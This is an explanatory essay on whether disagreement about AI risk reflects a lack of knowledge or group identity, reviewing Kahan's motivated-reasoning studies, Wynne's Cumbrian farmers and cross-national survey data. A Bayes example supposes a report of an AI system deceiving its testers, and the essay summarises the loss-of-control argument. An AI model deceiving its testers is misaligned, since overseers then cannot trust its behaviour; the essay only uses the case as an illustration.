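# Does understanding AI risk depend on knowledge or on identity and group allegiance?

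## The two explanations and the results that would tell them apart

People disagree about AI risk, the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The harms they have in mind range from lost jobs and privacy to loss of human control over AI systems and even human extinction. Two explanations that social scientists have given for disagreements about climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccines could also apply to AI risk. The first is that some people lack knowledge, and the second is that people who disagree belong to different groups.

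The deficit model is the view that people reject what experts say mainly because they lack knowledge, so information will close the gap. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, describes a broad version with two parts. One is that most people know little science, so they misunderstand scientists and fall for those who want to mislead them. The other is that people tend to judge risks quickly and by feeling, so a gripping story of harm can outweigh better evidence. If this is right, more knowledge and more careful thought should bring people's views closer to the evidence, and therefore to each other.

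The rival explanation, which Dan Kahan of Yale Law School has defended in a series of papers, is identity-protective cognition: the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. The argument for it in the numeracy paper is about incentives. Nothing that one ordinary citizen buys, says or votes for will noticeably change the climate, so a mistaken belief about global warming does that citizen almost no harm. But a belief that offends friends and colleagues can lose the citizen trust, standing and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for each person to attend to whatever evidence supports the group's view, even though everyone is worse off if everyone does this. Finding out what one's friends think takes no science, but people who reason well can also find support for the group's position that most of its members could not have found themselves.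 So knowledge and skill might increase disagreement between groups.

Kahan and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is rare, because very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, or over the health risk of cell phone radiation. On questions like those, Kahan and colleagues expect knowledge to have roughly the effect the deficit model predicts. Their theory therefore applies to AI only to the extent that views about AI have become a sign of group membership.

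### What counts as knowledge, and what counts as identity

"Knowledge" and "identity" each cover several things, and a study's answer can depend on which of these things it measures. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres measured three kinds of knowledge separately. They asked 12 questions about basic facts (can antibiotics cure viruses?) and 9 about scientific method (how does a theory differ from a hypothesis?). They tested reasoning partly with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Researchers also measure reasoning through numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, which they test with word problems.

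Surveys about AI often measure self-assessed knowledge, or how much a person says they know. This is much easier to measure than objective knowledge, or what the person gets right on a test of facts, but the two can differ.

Familiarity with a specific argument is a separate kind of knowledge. One well-known argument about loss of human control holds that a system more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers might be unable to correct it. A machine-learning engineer could get full marks on a test of how language models work without ever having thought this argument through, while a philosophy student who knew it in detail could fail the test. Each could sincerely believe that the other does not understand AI risk.

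Researchers in the United States usually measure identity by party. The numeracy paper combined a seven-point question about party with a five-point question about ideology. It also describes an alternative measure, cultural worldview, which covers a person's values about hierarchy versus equality and individual freedom versus collective control. It reports that worldview scores give the same kind of result as party, only stronger. Both are indirect measures of identity. The Cultural Cognition Project, the Yale group to which Kahan belongs, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, and treats political outlook as a stand-in for the smaller circles whose approval people need.

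For AI, those circles may well be professional or intellectual. Kahan (2015) asked whether scientists are any less prone to identity-protective cognition than the public, and pointed to research in the sociology of science on how affiliations and theoretical commitments shape what scientists observe. An AI safety researcher who stopped worrying about extinction, or an engineer at an AI company who started, could face the social penalties that the theory describes. Either could also lose income, which is a separate motive. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan distinguishes protecting an identity from protecting an economic interest, and argues that economic interest poorly explains who believes what about climate change. Among people who work on AI, group membership and salary often come together, so it is harder to tell which one is influencing their beliefs.

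### Two opposite predictions from one model

The deficit model clearly predicts that people who learn more about climate change will worry more about it, but it makes two contradictory predictions about AI.

Safety advocates expect knowledge to alarm people. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against the extinction risk it sees in superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), wrote that most decision-makers and most of the public are "still in the dark". By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In a comment on that campaign, ControlAI wrote that "the bottleneck right now is lack of awareness".

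Some developers expect knowledge to calm people, or at least to give them a more balanced view. Mullick (2026), in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears*, reported that Andrew Feldman, who runs the AI chip maker Cerebras, answered the warnings by pointing to AI's potential benefits. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian report of the same remarks, *Генеральний директор Cerebras спростовує попередження ШІ про кінець світу*, wrote that Feldman wants AI leaders to spend more time telling people about a world in which their grandchildren never meet anyone who dies of cancer. Feldman's version of the view is mild, since he also called for care and sensible regulation. In academic work, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which compares AI influencers with members of the US public, similarly lists limited understanding of how AI works among the drivers of what it calls "AI-phobia".

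Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, criticizes the warnings even more bluntly, but he does not fit here. Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang accuses AI leaders who talk about catastrophe of hidden motives. That is a different charge from ignorance, and no amount of information would answer it.

### The test as an equation

Suppose a survey measures how concerned people are about one named harm, what they know, and which of two groups they belong to. A standard way to analyse the answers is to fit this equation:

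concern = a + b1·K + b2·G + b3·K·G

K is knowledge, measured in standard deviations from the average, so K is 0 for a person of average knowledge and +1 for someone well above average. G is +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of the other. The coefficient b1 is the effect of knowledge averaged over the two groups, and b2 is the effect of group for a person of average knowledge. The last term is the interaction, which allows the effect of knowledge to differ between the groups.

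For the group with G = +1, concern is a + b1·K + b2 + b3·K. For the other group it is a + b1·K − b2 − b3·K. Subtract one from the other and the gap between people with the same knowledge is

gap = 2(b2 + b3·K)

With invented numbers, let b2 = 1 and compare people one standard deviation below average knowledge with people one above.

| b3 (invented) | Gap at K = −1 | Gap at K = +1 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
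| −0.5 | 3 | 1 | Knowledge unites |
| +0.5 | 1 | 3 | Knowledge divides |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Knowledge and group matter separately |

The deficit model predicts that the gap between the groups shrinks as knowledge increases, while identity-protective cognition predicts that it grows. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reported a growing gap on climate change. When b3 is zero, the gap is the same at every level of knowledge, but knowledge may still move both groups (if b1 is not zero). If it does, neither ignorance nor tribalism is the whole explanation.

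In a purer form of the deficit model, group has no effect of its own. If b2 and b3 are both zero, b1 is 1, and average K is +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, the better-informed group will be one point more concerned on average. A pollster who reported only the two averages would see a group difference, but it would disappear in a comparison of people with equal knowledge.

The size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show whether knowledge raises or lowers concern. One extra standard deviation of knowledge changes concern by b1 + b3 in one group and b1 − b3 in the other. If b1 is 0 and b3 is 0.5, knowledge makes one group more worried and the other less. If b1 is 0.8 and b3 is still 0.5, knowledge makes both groups more worried, by 1.3 and 0.3 points, but they still move apart. Safety advocates and developers disagree about the sign of b1, which advocates should expect to be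 positive and developers negative. The deficit model and identity-protective cognition differ mostly in their predictions about b3, so a study can settle one of these disagreements without settling the other.

Pennycook and colleagues compare four accounts that fit into the same equation. If ideology biases everyone's reasoning to a similar degree, b2 should be large. If skilled reasoners distort the evidence most, b3 should widen the gap. If people go wrong because they lack facts, b1 should be large when K is a test of facts. If they go wrong because they don't think carefully, b1 should be large when K is a test of reasoning. Several of these accounts could be true together.

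### Why the equation cannot settle causes

A survey can estimate all four numbers precisely and still not show what causes what. People who are already worried about AI may read more about it, in which case their concern leads to their knowledge. People whose jobs involve AI may both know more about it and have reasons to like it.

Prior belief, what a person already thought about a factual question before seeing new evidence, is the most awkward rival, because it can imitate group loyalty almost perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds a person gives to a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people read a report about an AI system that deceived its testers, and both consider such a report twice as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as if it is safe. One starts at odds of 1 to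 4 and ends at 1 to 2, a move from 20% to about 33%. The other starts at 4 to 1 and ends at 8 to 1, from 80% to about 89%. They still disagree sharply, and neither has protected an identity. (The numbers are invented.)

If identity-protective cognition were at work, it would change the factor of two, because people would count the report as strong evidence when it suited their group and as weak evidence when it did not. But people also discount evidence that contradicts their existing beliefs, whatever their group. Kahan (2016) argues that the two are easy to confuse, since identity can be a "third variable" that shapes both the earlier belief and the reading of the new evidence.

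Experiments give only limited help in telling the two explanations apart. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examined two common randomised designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often change more than political motivation. For example, the switched conclusion may also contradict what a participant honestly believed beforehand, and the participant may have good reason to distrust the switched source.

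Trust is another possible explanation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and actively searched for information tended to be more aware of EU rules. In line with earlier research, it concluded that support for regulation depends instead on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. Someone can know exactly how a system works and still worry because they distrust the company that runs it. Personal experience may also matter. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), on opinion in Germany and the United States, treats it as an influence separate from partisanship.

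People may also follow elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or other prominent figure about which position belongs to which group. Hong noted that President Trump had rejected calls for more AI regulation. A Republican voter who agrees may be following Trump, or may have disliked regulation all along. Cues can also come with information. When ControlAI began briefing lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States, it could tell them that dozens of UK lawmakers from several parties already recognised the extinction risk. A lawmaker who signs up after such a meeting has learned both an argument and who else accepts it, and the number of signatures can't show how much each influenced the decision.

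### No settled answer to score people against

In the older disputes, researchers can ask whether knowledge moves people towards the expert consensus or away from it. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and experts similarly agree that approved GM foods and recommended vaccines are safe. The comparison with AI is seriously limited because experts disagree about extreme AI risk, meaning loss of human control or extinction, as surveys of AI researchers and forecasters between 2022 and 2026 confirm. Huang puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, set Huang's criticism beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of an AI catastrophe. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, concedes that his figure is close to a "wild guess".

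Researchers therefore cannot score concern about extreme AI risk as right or wrong. They can mark a person's answers about how a chatbot produces text, but they have no known probability of extinction to compare answers with. If more knowledgeable people disagree more about AI, that alone does not show which group is misreading the evidence, and if they agree more, they could still be wrong. The deficit model can also yield two opposite predictions here, because there is no consensus and each camp substitutes its own view.

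Informed people also tend to disagree about things that a quiz on current facts would not test. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and paired optimists with pessimists. In the pairs about existential risk, claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were resolved. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements, and claims about cause and effect were also over-represented among the root disagreements. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how gradually its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

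This seems to fit neither explanation well, since the speakers mostly do not lack facts or clash over values. But Koçak and colleagues studied what experts and near-experts said in public, and the speakers' stated reasons may differ from their real ones. Evidence for forecasts about superintelligence is also thin, so people might easily lean on their colleagues' views. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now rooted in forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity.

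## The deficit model and its tests, from 1985 to the 144-country survey

*The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), published by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy, made the best-known early case for teaching the public more science. A group chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued that wider understanding would make the country more prosperous and improve public and private decisions. The group thought hostility to science was weakening British industry. It also blamed public demands for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power stations partly on ignorance of how risks compare. It suspected few people knew that, out of 1,000 young regular smokers, about one would be murdered, six would die on the roads and 250 would die early from smoking.

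Later writers called this outlook the deficit model, usually as a criticism. The Bodmer group was more careful than the label suggests. It wrote that better understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus" on a disputed issue but should produce better-informed decisions.

The group had little evidence that knowledge makes people value science, because survey researchers had mostly measured attitudes rather than understanding. The most relevant survey, conducted in the US in 1982, ranked people by their interest in science and knowledge of it. In the top fifth, 90% thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% in the bottom three-fifths. But people who already like science are more likely to take an interest in it, so a ranking that mixes interest with knowledge can't show that knowledge made the difference.

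In 1988, Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant's group in Britain developed a purer measure of knowledge, a quiz on textbook science. People had to say, for example, whether the centre of the earth is very hot and whether all radioactivity is man-made. Scientists and governments worried at the time that a more sceptical public would mean less money for research, according to Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. Both Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, which seemed to explain the scepticism and to suggest that teaching people more science would reduce it, a hope summed up in the slogan "to know science is to love it".

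### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), described people who distrusted scientists for reasons that a quiz of scientific knowledge would have missed. He had interviewed hill sheep farmers at length in Cumbria, in northern England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 had deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

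The scientists had wrongly assumed that the caesium would behave as it does in alkaline clay, where it binds chemically and plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. This became clear only over the next two years. Meanwhile, farmers who took official advice and held on to their lambs could miss the deadline for compensation.

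The farmers also knew things the scientists did not. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in an enclosure, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly dropped the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

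Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. Scientists answered that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. A lesson on isotopes would probably not have reassured the farmers in 1986, because they did not trust the people who would have given it.

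Wynne concluded that people judge scientific information partly by how far they trust the institutions that provide it. He also argued that this trust depends on social relationships and identity. On this view, officials threatened the farmers' identity as specialists by ignoring their expertise. Lewis Wolpert, in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996), questioned whether the dispute was about social identities. At least some of the distrust has a simpler explanation: the scientists had been confidently wrong twice and had not admitted it, so anyone who kept track would have given their next claim less weight.

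The farmers' behaviour also differs from Kahan's identity-protective cognition, in which people believe what keeps them in good standing with their group. Some of the farmers had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and contamination from a local source would have been worse for their business than contamination from Chernobyl. They suspected Sellafield anyway, although mostly in private.

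A study of one community can't show how common this kind of distrust is, and these farmers were experts on the subject the scientists got wrong. Most people who answer surveys about GM food or AI have no comparable expertise. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), reanalysed the case as part of a theory of expertise that sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less.

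Critics of the deficit model won the argument over policy. The Royal Society's *Science for society* (2026), the successor to its Bodmer report, describes a House of Lords report from 2000 as a turning point. The Lords committee objected that the model treated the public as passive and called for dialogue. But the policy debate did not settle the statistical question of whether people who know more about science view it more favorably.

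### What 193 surveys found

Allum and colleagues answered that question with the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys conducted in 40 countries from 1989 onwards. Because they did not rely on published results, their estimates were less affected by journals' tendency to prefer striking findings. For each survey they estimated the link between quiz score and attitude among people of the same age, gender and education. Many surveys asked about several technologies, so this produced 499 estimates.

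The average of all of them is 0.08. This means that if one person scores a standard deviation higher than another on the quiz, the first will on average be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Later authors usually quote a different number from the same paper, 0.14, which applies only to general knowledge and attitudes to science in general. The link varies a lot with the subject, as one can see by adding up the terms of the published model:

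| Subject of the attitude questions | Link with general science knowledge |
|---|---|
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 |
| Science in general | 0.14 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| GM food | 0.03 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 |

The figures for genetic medicine and nuclear power are not reliably different from 0.14, but the two lowest figures are. Allum and colleagues conclude that general knowledge is unrelated to attitudes to GM food, although scores on a biology and genetics quiz predict those attitudes somewhat better.

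The negative figure for environmental science is easy to misread because one statement on that scale was that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. Someone who disagrees is scored as less favourable, but may only doubt that a technical fix is coming. Knowing more science could reasonably make a person less optimistic about what science will deliver.

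Some earlier studies that Allum and colleagues review found stronger exceptions. In Britain, people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos. Another British study found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it, which suggests that knowledge can make opinions firmer without moving them in any one direction.

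Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the estimates, and the topic of the questions mattered far more.

### The 144-country survey

Most of those 40 countries were rich or middle-income. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) extended the test to countries with over 90% of the world's population. They used the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries, and found that people with higher science literacy had more favourable attitudes to science in every country except Morocco. They looked for an error in the Moroccan data but could not find one.

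To see how much of this was due to other differences between people, they controlled for sex, age, income, employment and science education, and for national characteristics such as wealth and inequality. With these controls, the standardised coefficient was 0.158, close to the 0.14 from 2008. This estimate is based on the 107,366 people in 124 countries with complete data. The link's direction varies much less across countries than its size. Before controls, the unstandardised coefficient averages 0.24 across countries, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

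If two people are alike on all the controls but one is a standard deviation higher in science literacy, that person will on average be 0.158 standard deviations more favourable to science. People with the same level of knowledge differ from each other by much more than that. If attitudes are roughly normally distributed, the better-informed person will be more favourable about 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Knowing someone's science literacy therefore helps very little in guessing their attitude, although a difference of this size can be visible across a whole population.

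The measure of literacy is weak, as Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge. It has three questions:

- whether studying diseases is part of science
- how well the person understood a definition of "science" and "scientists" that the interviewer had just read out
- whether the person had heard of a vaccine before that day

None of these is much like the true-or-false quizzes. The second asks people to assess their own understanding, and the third barely distinguishes between people in a country where almost everyone has heard of vaccines. Sturgis and colleagues argue that the true coefficient is probably higher, because a crude measure makes a real link look weaker. That is right if the errors are random, but some may not be. "Yes" is the correct answer to two of the literacy questions and the favourable answer to two of the three attitude questions, so people who tend to say yes to interviewers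 would score higher on both measures, which could create part of the link.

Respondents also rated their own knowledge of science. These ratings were positively linked to attitude too, but the coefficient fell by about half, from 0.139 to 0.070 (unstandardised), when Sturgis and colleagues added literacy and the controls. The link with literacy weakened less. Neither result shows what causes what, and Sturgis and colleagues say that people who like science may then learn more about it.

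The attitude questions were also very general. They covered how many people in the country benefit from scientists' work, whether that work benefits "people like you", and whether science and technology will improve life for the next generation. Someone could give the favourable answer to all three and still refuse to live near a nuclear waste store. An AI researcher who fears loss of human control could give the same answers as a colleague who thinks that fear is absurd. A coefficient of 0.158 for science in general is therefore weak evidence about whether people will accept a particular risk, and the 2008 results suggest that the link disappears for some technologies.

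### Knowledge, conspiracy belief and mistrust

Sturgis and Allum (2004) tested the deficit model and Wynne's account in a single analysis, and found that knowledge clearly mattered but that its effect depended on other factors. Süerdem, Zdravkov and Ivanov made a much larger attempt in *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (September 2026), using a survey of 35,075 people across Europe from the spring of 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked whether people who know less science mistrust it more because they are more likely to believe in conspiracies, such as hidden agendas or the suppression of discoveries.

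Their answer is partly yes. With other factors held constant, a person one standard deviation higher in knowledge is 0.41 standard deviations lower in conspiracy belief. Each standard deviation of conspiracy belief goes with 0.14 standard deviations more mistrust, so the link between knowledge and mistrust through conspiracy belief is about −0.06 (−0.41 × 0.14). The direct link between knowledge and mistrust is −0.10. The two add up to about −0.16, almost the same size as the coefficient in the 144-country survey. The paper gives a total of −0.26, but that figure seems to be in the scales' raw units and so not comparable with the others.

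Two other beliefs had stronger links with mistrust: that science mainly benefits the better-off (a direct coefficient of 0.29) and that scientists have poor character, for instance that they are arrogant or immoral (0.21). Both resemble the complaints of Wynne's farmers, and people can hold them without believing in any conspiracy. The total link between knowledge and mistrust was over a third weaker in the more religious regions than in the less religious ones.

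The step from knowledge to conspiracy belief is probably the least secure part of the model. Süerdem and colleagues took both measures from the same set of ten questions, and two questions about human evolution counted towards both, so some of the 0.41 link may come from how the two were measured. The knowledge scale was also not very reliable. Since the survey questioned each person only once, mistrust could be leading people to conspiracy theories and not the other way round. In a comparison of regions instead of individuals, the link between conspiracy belief and mistrust almost vanished once Süerdem and colleagues accounted for how unfairly people thought the benefits of science were shared.

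A British survey of 4,262 adults, also from September 2026, supports a similar conclusion. Research Agenda's *Data: Public trust in scientists* (2026) reports that researchers at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science found that trust depends less on how expert people think scientists are than on whether scientists seem to be "on the side of people like them". Only 34% of people had high trust in scientists who work for private companies, compared with 54% for climate scientists. This matters for AI risk because many of the most prominent people on both sides of the debate work for AI companies.

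On this evidence, knowledge matters a little on average and tends to matter least when the technology is contested. Nuclear power is an exception, because it was controversial but its coefficient is close to the one for science in general. A coefficient near zero could also mean that knowledge moves two groups in opposite directions (b3 in the earlier equation). Allum and colleagues could not check for this because they had no measure of political or cultural group. Researchers studying climate change had such measures, and some reported that the most science-literate people were also the most polarised.

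## Climate change and the case for identity, 2006 to 2017

Dan Kahan and his collaborators ran many of the studies behind the claim that knowledge can polarise people. They usually measure identity by cultural worldview, which they score on two scales adapted from the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work. The hierarchy scale measures how far a person accepts a social order in which authority depends on things like gender, race and class. It includes the statement "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism scale measures whether a person thinks people should look after themselves without interference or society should secure everyone's welfare. It includes the statement "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

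Hierarchical individualists score high on both scales, and egalitarian communitarians score low on both. Kahan's theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will doubt environmental and technological risks, because they value commerce and industry, and taking those risks seriously would justify restricting both. Egalitarian communitarians tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality, so it suits them to believe that industry is also dangerous.

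The scales, like party affiliation, measure group membership only indirectly. All six statements on the short version of the individualism scale mention government. Someone who thinks the government interferes too much has a reason to resist climate policy, and perhaps to doubt the problem that would justify it, even if none of their friends care about the subject.

### How a wrong belief can pay

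Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, use two examples to illustrate the incentive to share the beliefs of one's group. Coworkers at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City might shun a hierarchical individualist if he said he was anxious about the climate. An egalitarian English professor in Boston would risk the same treatment if she told her colleagues the scientific consensus was a hoax.

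As an invented example, suppose a bad climate policy would cost every American $10,000, and one person's belief has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the policy. That person's expected cost of being wrong is $10,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or a hundredth of a cent, which is less than almost any friendship is worth. But if everyone reasons this way and the bad policy goes ahead, each person loses the full $10,000. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, like the overgrazing of a shared pasture.

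The argument about incentives explains why people would say what their group says better than it explains why they would believe it. The refinery worker could worry privately, much as some of Wynne's sheep farmers privately suspected Sellafield. Kahan and colleagues answer by citing psychological research on how people unconsciously seek out and credit information that supports their values, partly to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. That is a separate claim, which the incentive argument doesn't establish.

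The argument also depends on the person's belief having no practical effect, so it applies less well to a regulator or the head of an AI company, whose view of AI risk could change what happens. Both do, however, have professional standing to protect.

### The climate survey

In January 2010, Kahan and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,540 US adults how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity. People answered on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), and the average was 5.7. They also took a test of eight science questions and a numeracy test of 14 problems. Most people knew that the centre of the earth is very hot (86%). Only 12% could work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. (It is five cents.)

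Contrary to the deficit model, concern about climate change fell slightly as science literacy and numeracy scores rose. The correlation was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

Worldview made a far bigger difference. Hierarchical individualists gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15, compared with 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians. Ignorance of basic science can't explain this gap, because hierarchical individualists scored slightly higher on average in both numeracy (8.0 versus 7.5) and science literacy (6.3 versus 6.0).

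Kahan and colleagues then combined the two tests into a single score. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of +0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The groups were therefore furthest apart among people who did best on the tests, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

It is easy to miss how little the gap grew. The published regression has the same form as the equation introduced earlier. With G = +1 for hierarchical individualists and −1 for egalitarian communitarians, and with the coefficients for the two worldview scales added together, b1 is −0.04, b2 is −0.76 and b3 is −0.07. These are in standard deviations of concern. The gap widens with knowledge because b2 and b3 have the same sign, but b2 is more than ten times as large as b3. The survey also asked about nuclear power, and the following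 table converts both sets of results into points on the 0 to 10 scale:

| | Climate change | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups, one standard deviation below the average score | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Gap between the groups, one standard deviation above the average score | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Change in concern per standard deviation of score, hierarchical individualists | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Change in concern per standard deviation of score, egalitarian communitarians | +0.1 | −0.6 |

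On climate change, most of the gap in concern between worldview groups exists even among people with low test scores, and the gap is about a fifth larger among people with high scores. Test scores alone account for 1% of the variation in concern, and adding worldview raises this to 30%. Allowing the effect of test scores to differ between groups adds only about 0.3 of a percentage point. The statistical evidence that the gap grows with scores is also weak, with a p-value of about 0.045, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

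Kahan and colleagues point out that interactions of this size are normal in surveys. The deficit model predicts that knowledge closes the gap, so even an unchanged gap would contradict it. The survey therefore counts against the model even if the gap's growth was due to chance. It gives much weaker support to the idea that learning science makes people more divided. None of the eight science questions was about the climate, a choice that other researchers later disputed.

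The gap seems to grow more with test scores when identity is measured by party and ideology. Party and ideology account for less of the variation in concern about climate change than the two worldview scales do (24% compared with 31%). But when Kahan and colleagues combined concern about climate change and nuclear power into one score, their regression implied that the gap between a typical liberal Democrat and a typical conservative Republican nearly doubled, from 0.58 standard deviations at low test scores to 1.10 at high ones.

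In both groups, people with higher test scores worried less about nuclear power, but worry fell more steeply among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups widened as scores rose. Test scores alone accounted for 9% of the variation in concern, and worldview added another 6 percentage points. The results on nuclear power therefore support both the view that knowledge reduces worry and the view that identity divides people.

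### The skin cream and the gun ban

The survey couldn't show how people handle a particular piece of evidence, and Kahan and colleagues had said their interpretation needed experimental tests. In the spring of 2013 they gave 1,111 US adults a table of invented results and asked what it showed. They released their paper on motivated numeracy that September and published it in a journal in 2017.

Each person saw one of four versions of the problem. One was about patients with a skin rash, some of whom had used a new cream for two weeks:

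| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People had to say whether those who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Two shortcuts suggest that the cream works, since 223 is much more than 75 and also more than 107. But comparing 223 with 75 ignores the patients who recovered without the cream. Comparing 223 with 107 ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it. To get the right answer, one has to work out the share of each group that improved:

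- with the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298, or about 75%
- without the cream, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128, or about 84%

Patients who used the cream did worse, so both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, link the mistake to a common difficulty with fractions, which also leads students to think 4/12 is larger than 2/3 because its numbers are bigger. In the second version of the problem, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so 223 of the patients who used the cream got worse and the correct answer was that the cream helped.

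The other two versions used the same four numbers to show how many cities, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, had seen crime fall or rise. When 223 appeared under "decrease in crime", the shortcuts suggested that the ban had worked, but the percentages showed that cities with a ban had done worse than those without. A liberal Democrat could therefore get a welcome answer from the shortcuts, while a conservative Republican had to do the division to get one. Swapping the headings reversed their positions.

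Overall, 59% of people got the problem wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing. In the skin cream versions, more numerate people did better, but the share answering correctly reached 75% only among roughly the top tenth in numeracy. Politics made no meaningful difference to these answers.

When the question was about guns, people with low numeracy (three of nine questions right) were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it favoured the other. Among people with high numeracy (seven right), the difference was 45 points. The increase of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36.

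The next table shows where the increase came from. It gives the advantage, in percentage points, that highly numerate people had over less numerate people with the same politics:

| | Correct answer was welcome | Correct answer was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer suited them. Kahan and colleagues infer that highly numerate people stopped thinking when a shortcut gave them an answer they liked, and did the calculation when it gave them one they disliked. If everyone had picked their side's answer without looking at the numbers, less numerate people would have done as well as highly numerate people when the correct answer was welcome, but they did worse.

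This experiment is better evidence than the climate survey, because Kahan and colleagues controlled what people read and assigned the versions. But only about a tenth of the sample got seven or more questions right, and half of those people probably read the skin cream versions. That leaves about 55 highly numerate people for the gun versions, divided between two sets of headings and across the political spectrum. The estimates for high numeracy therefore depend heavily on the regression model.

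Kahan and colleagues also found a result they had not predicted. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban had increased crime than when the data showed that it had reduced crime. Allegiance can't easily explain this, since the estimate is for someone in the political middle. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views already expected a gun ban to fail. If expectations alone can shift answers by 26 points, they might also account for much of the 25-point partisan difference at low numeracy, because Democrats and Republicans expect gun control to have different effects.

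Kahan and colleagues did not measure what people believed about gun control beforehand, so the experiment can't separate prior belief from allegiance. (Yu and Opfer, who did measure it, found motivated numeracy by prior attitude but not by political identity.)

### Nanotechnology, an unfamiliar technology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer precedent for AI than guns or climate change. Researchers could study opinion on it before most people had heard of it, whereas most Americans had an opinion on guns and the climate long before anyone surveyed them. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reported that about 80% of people in a US study knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 90% had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

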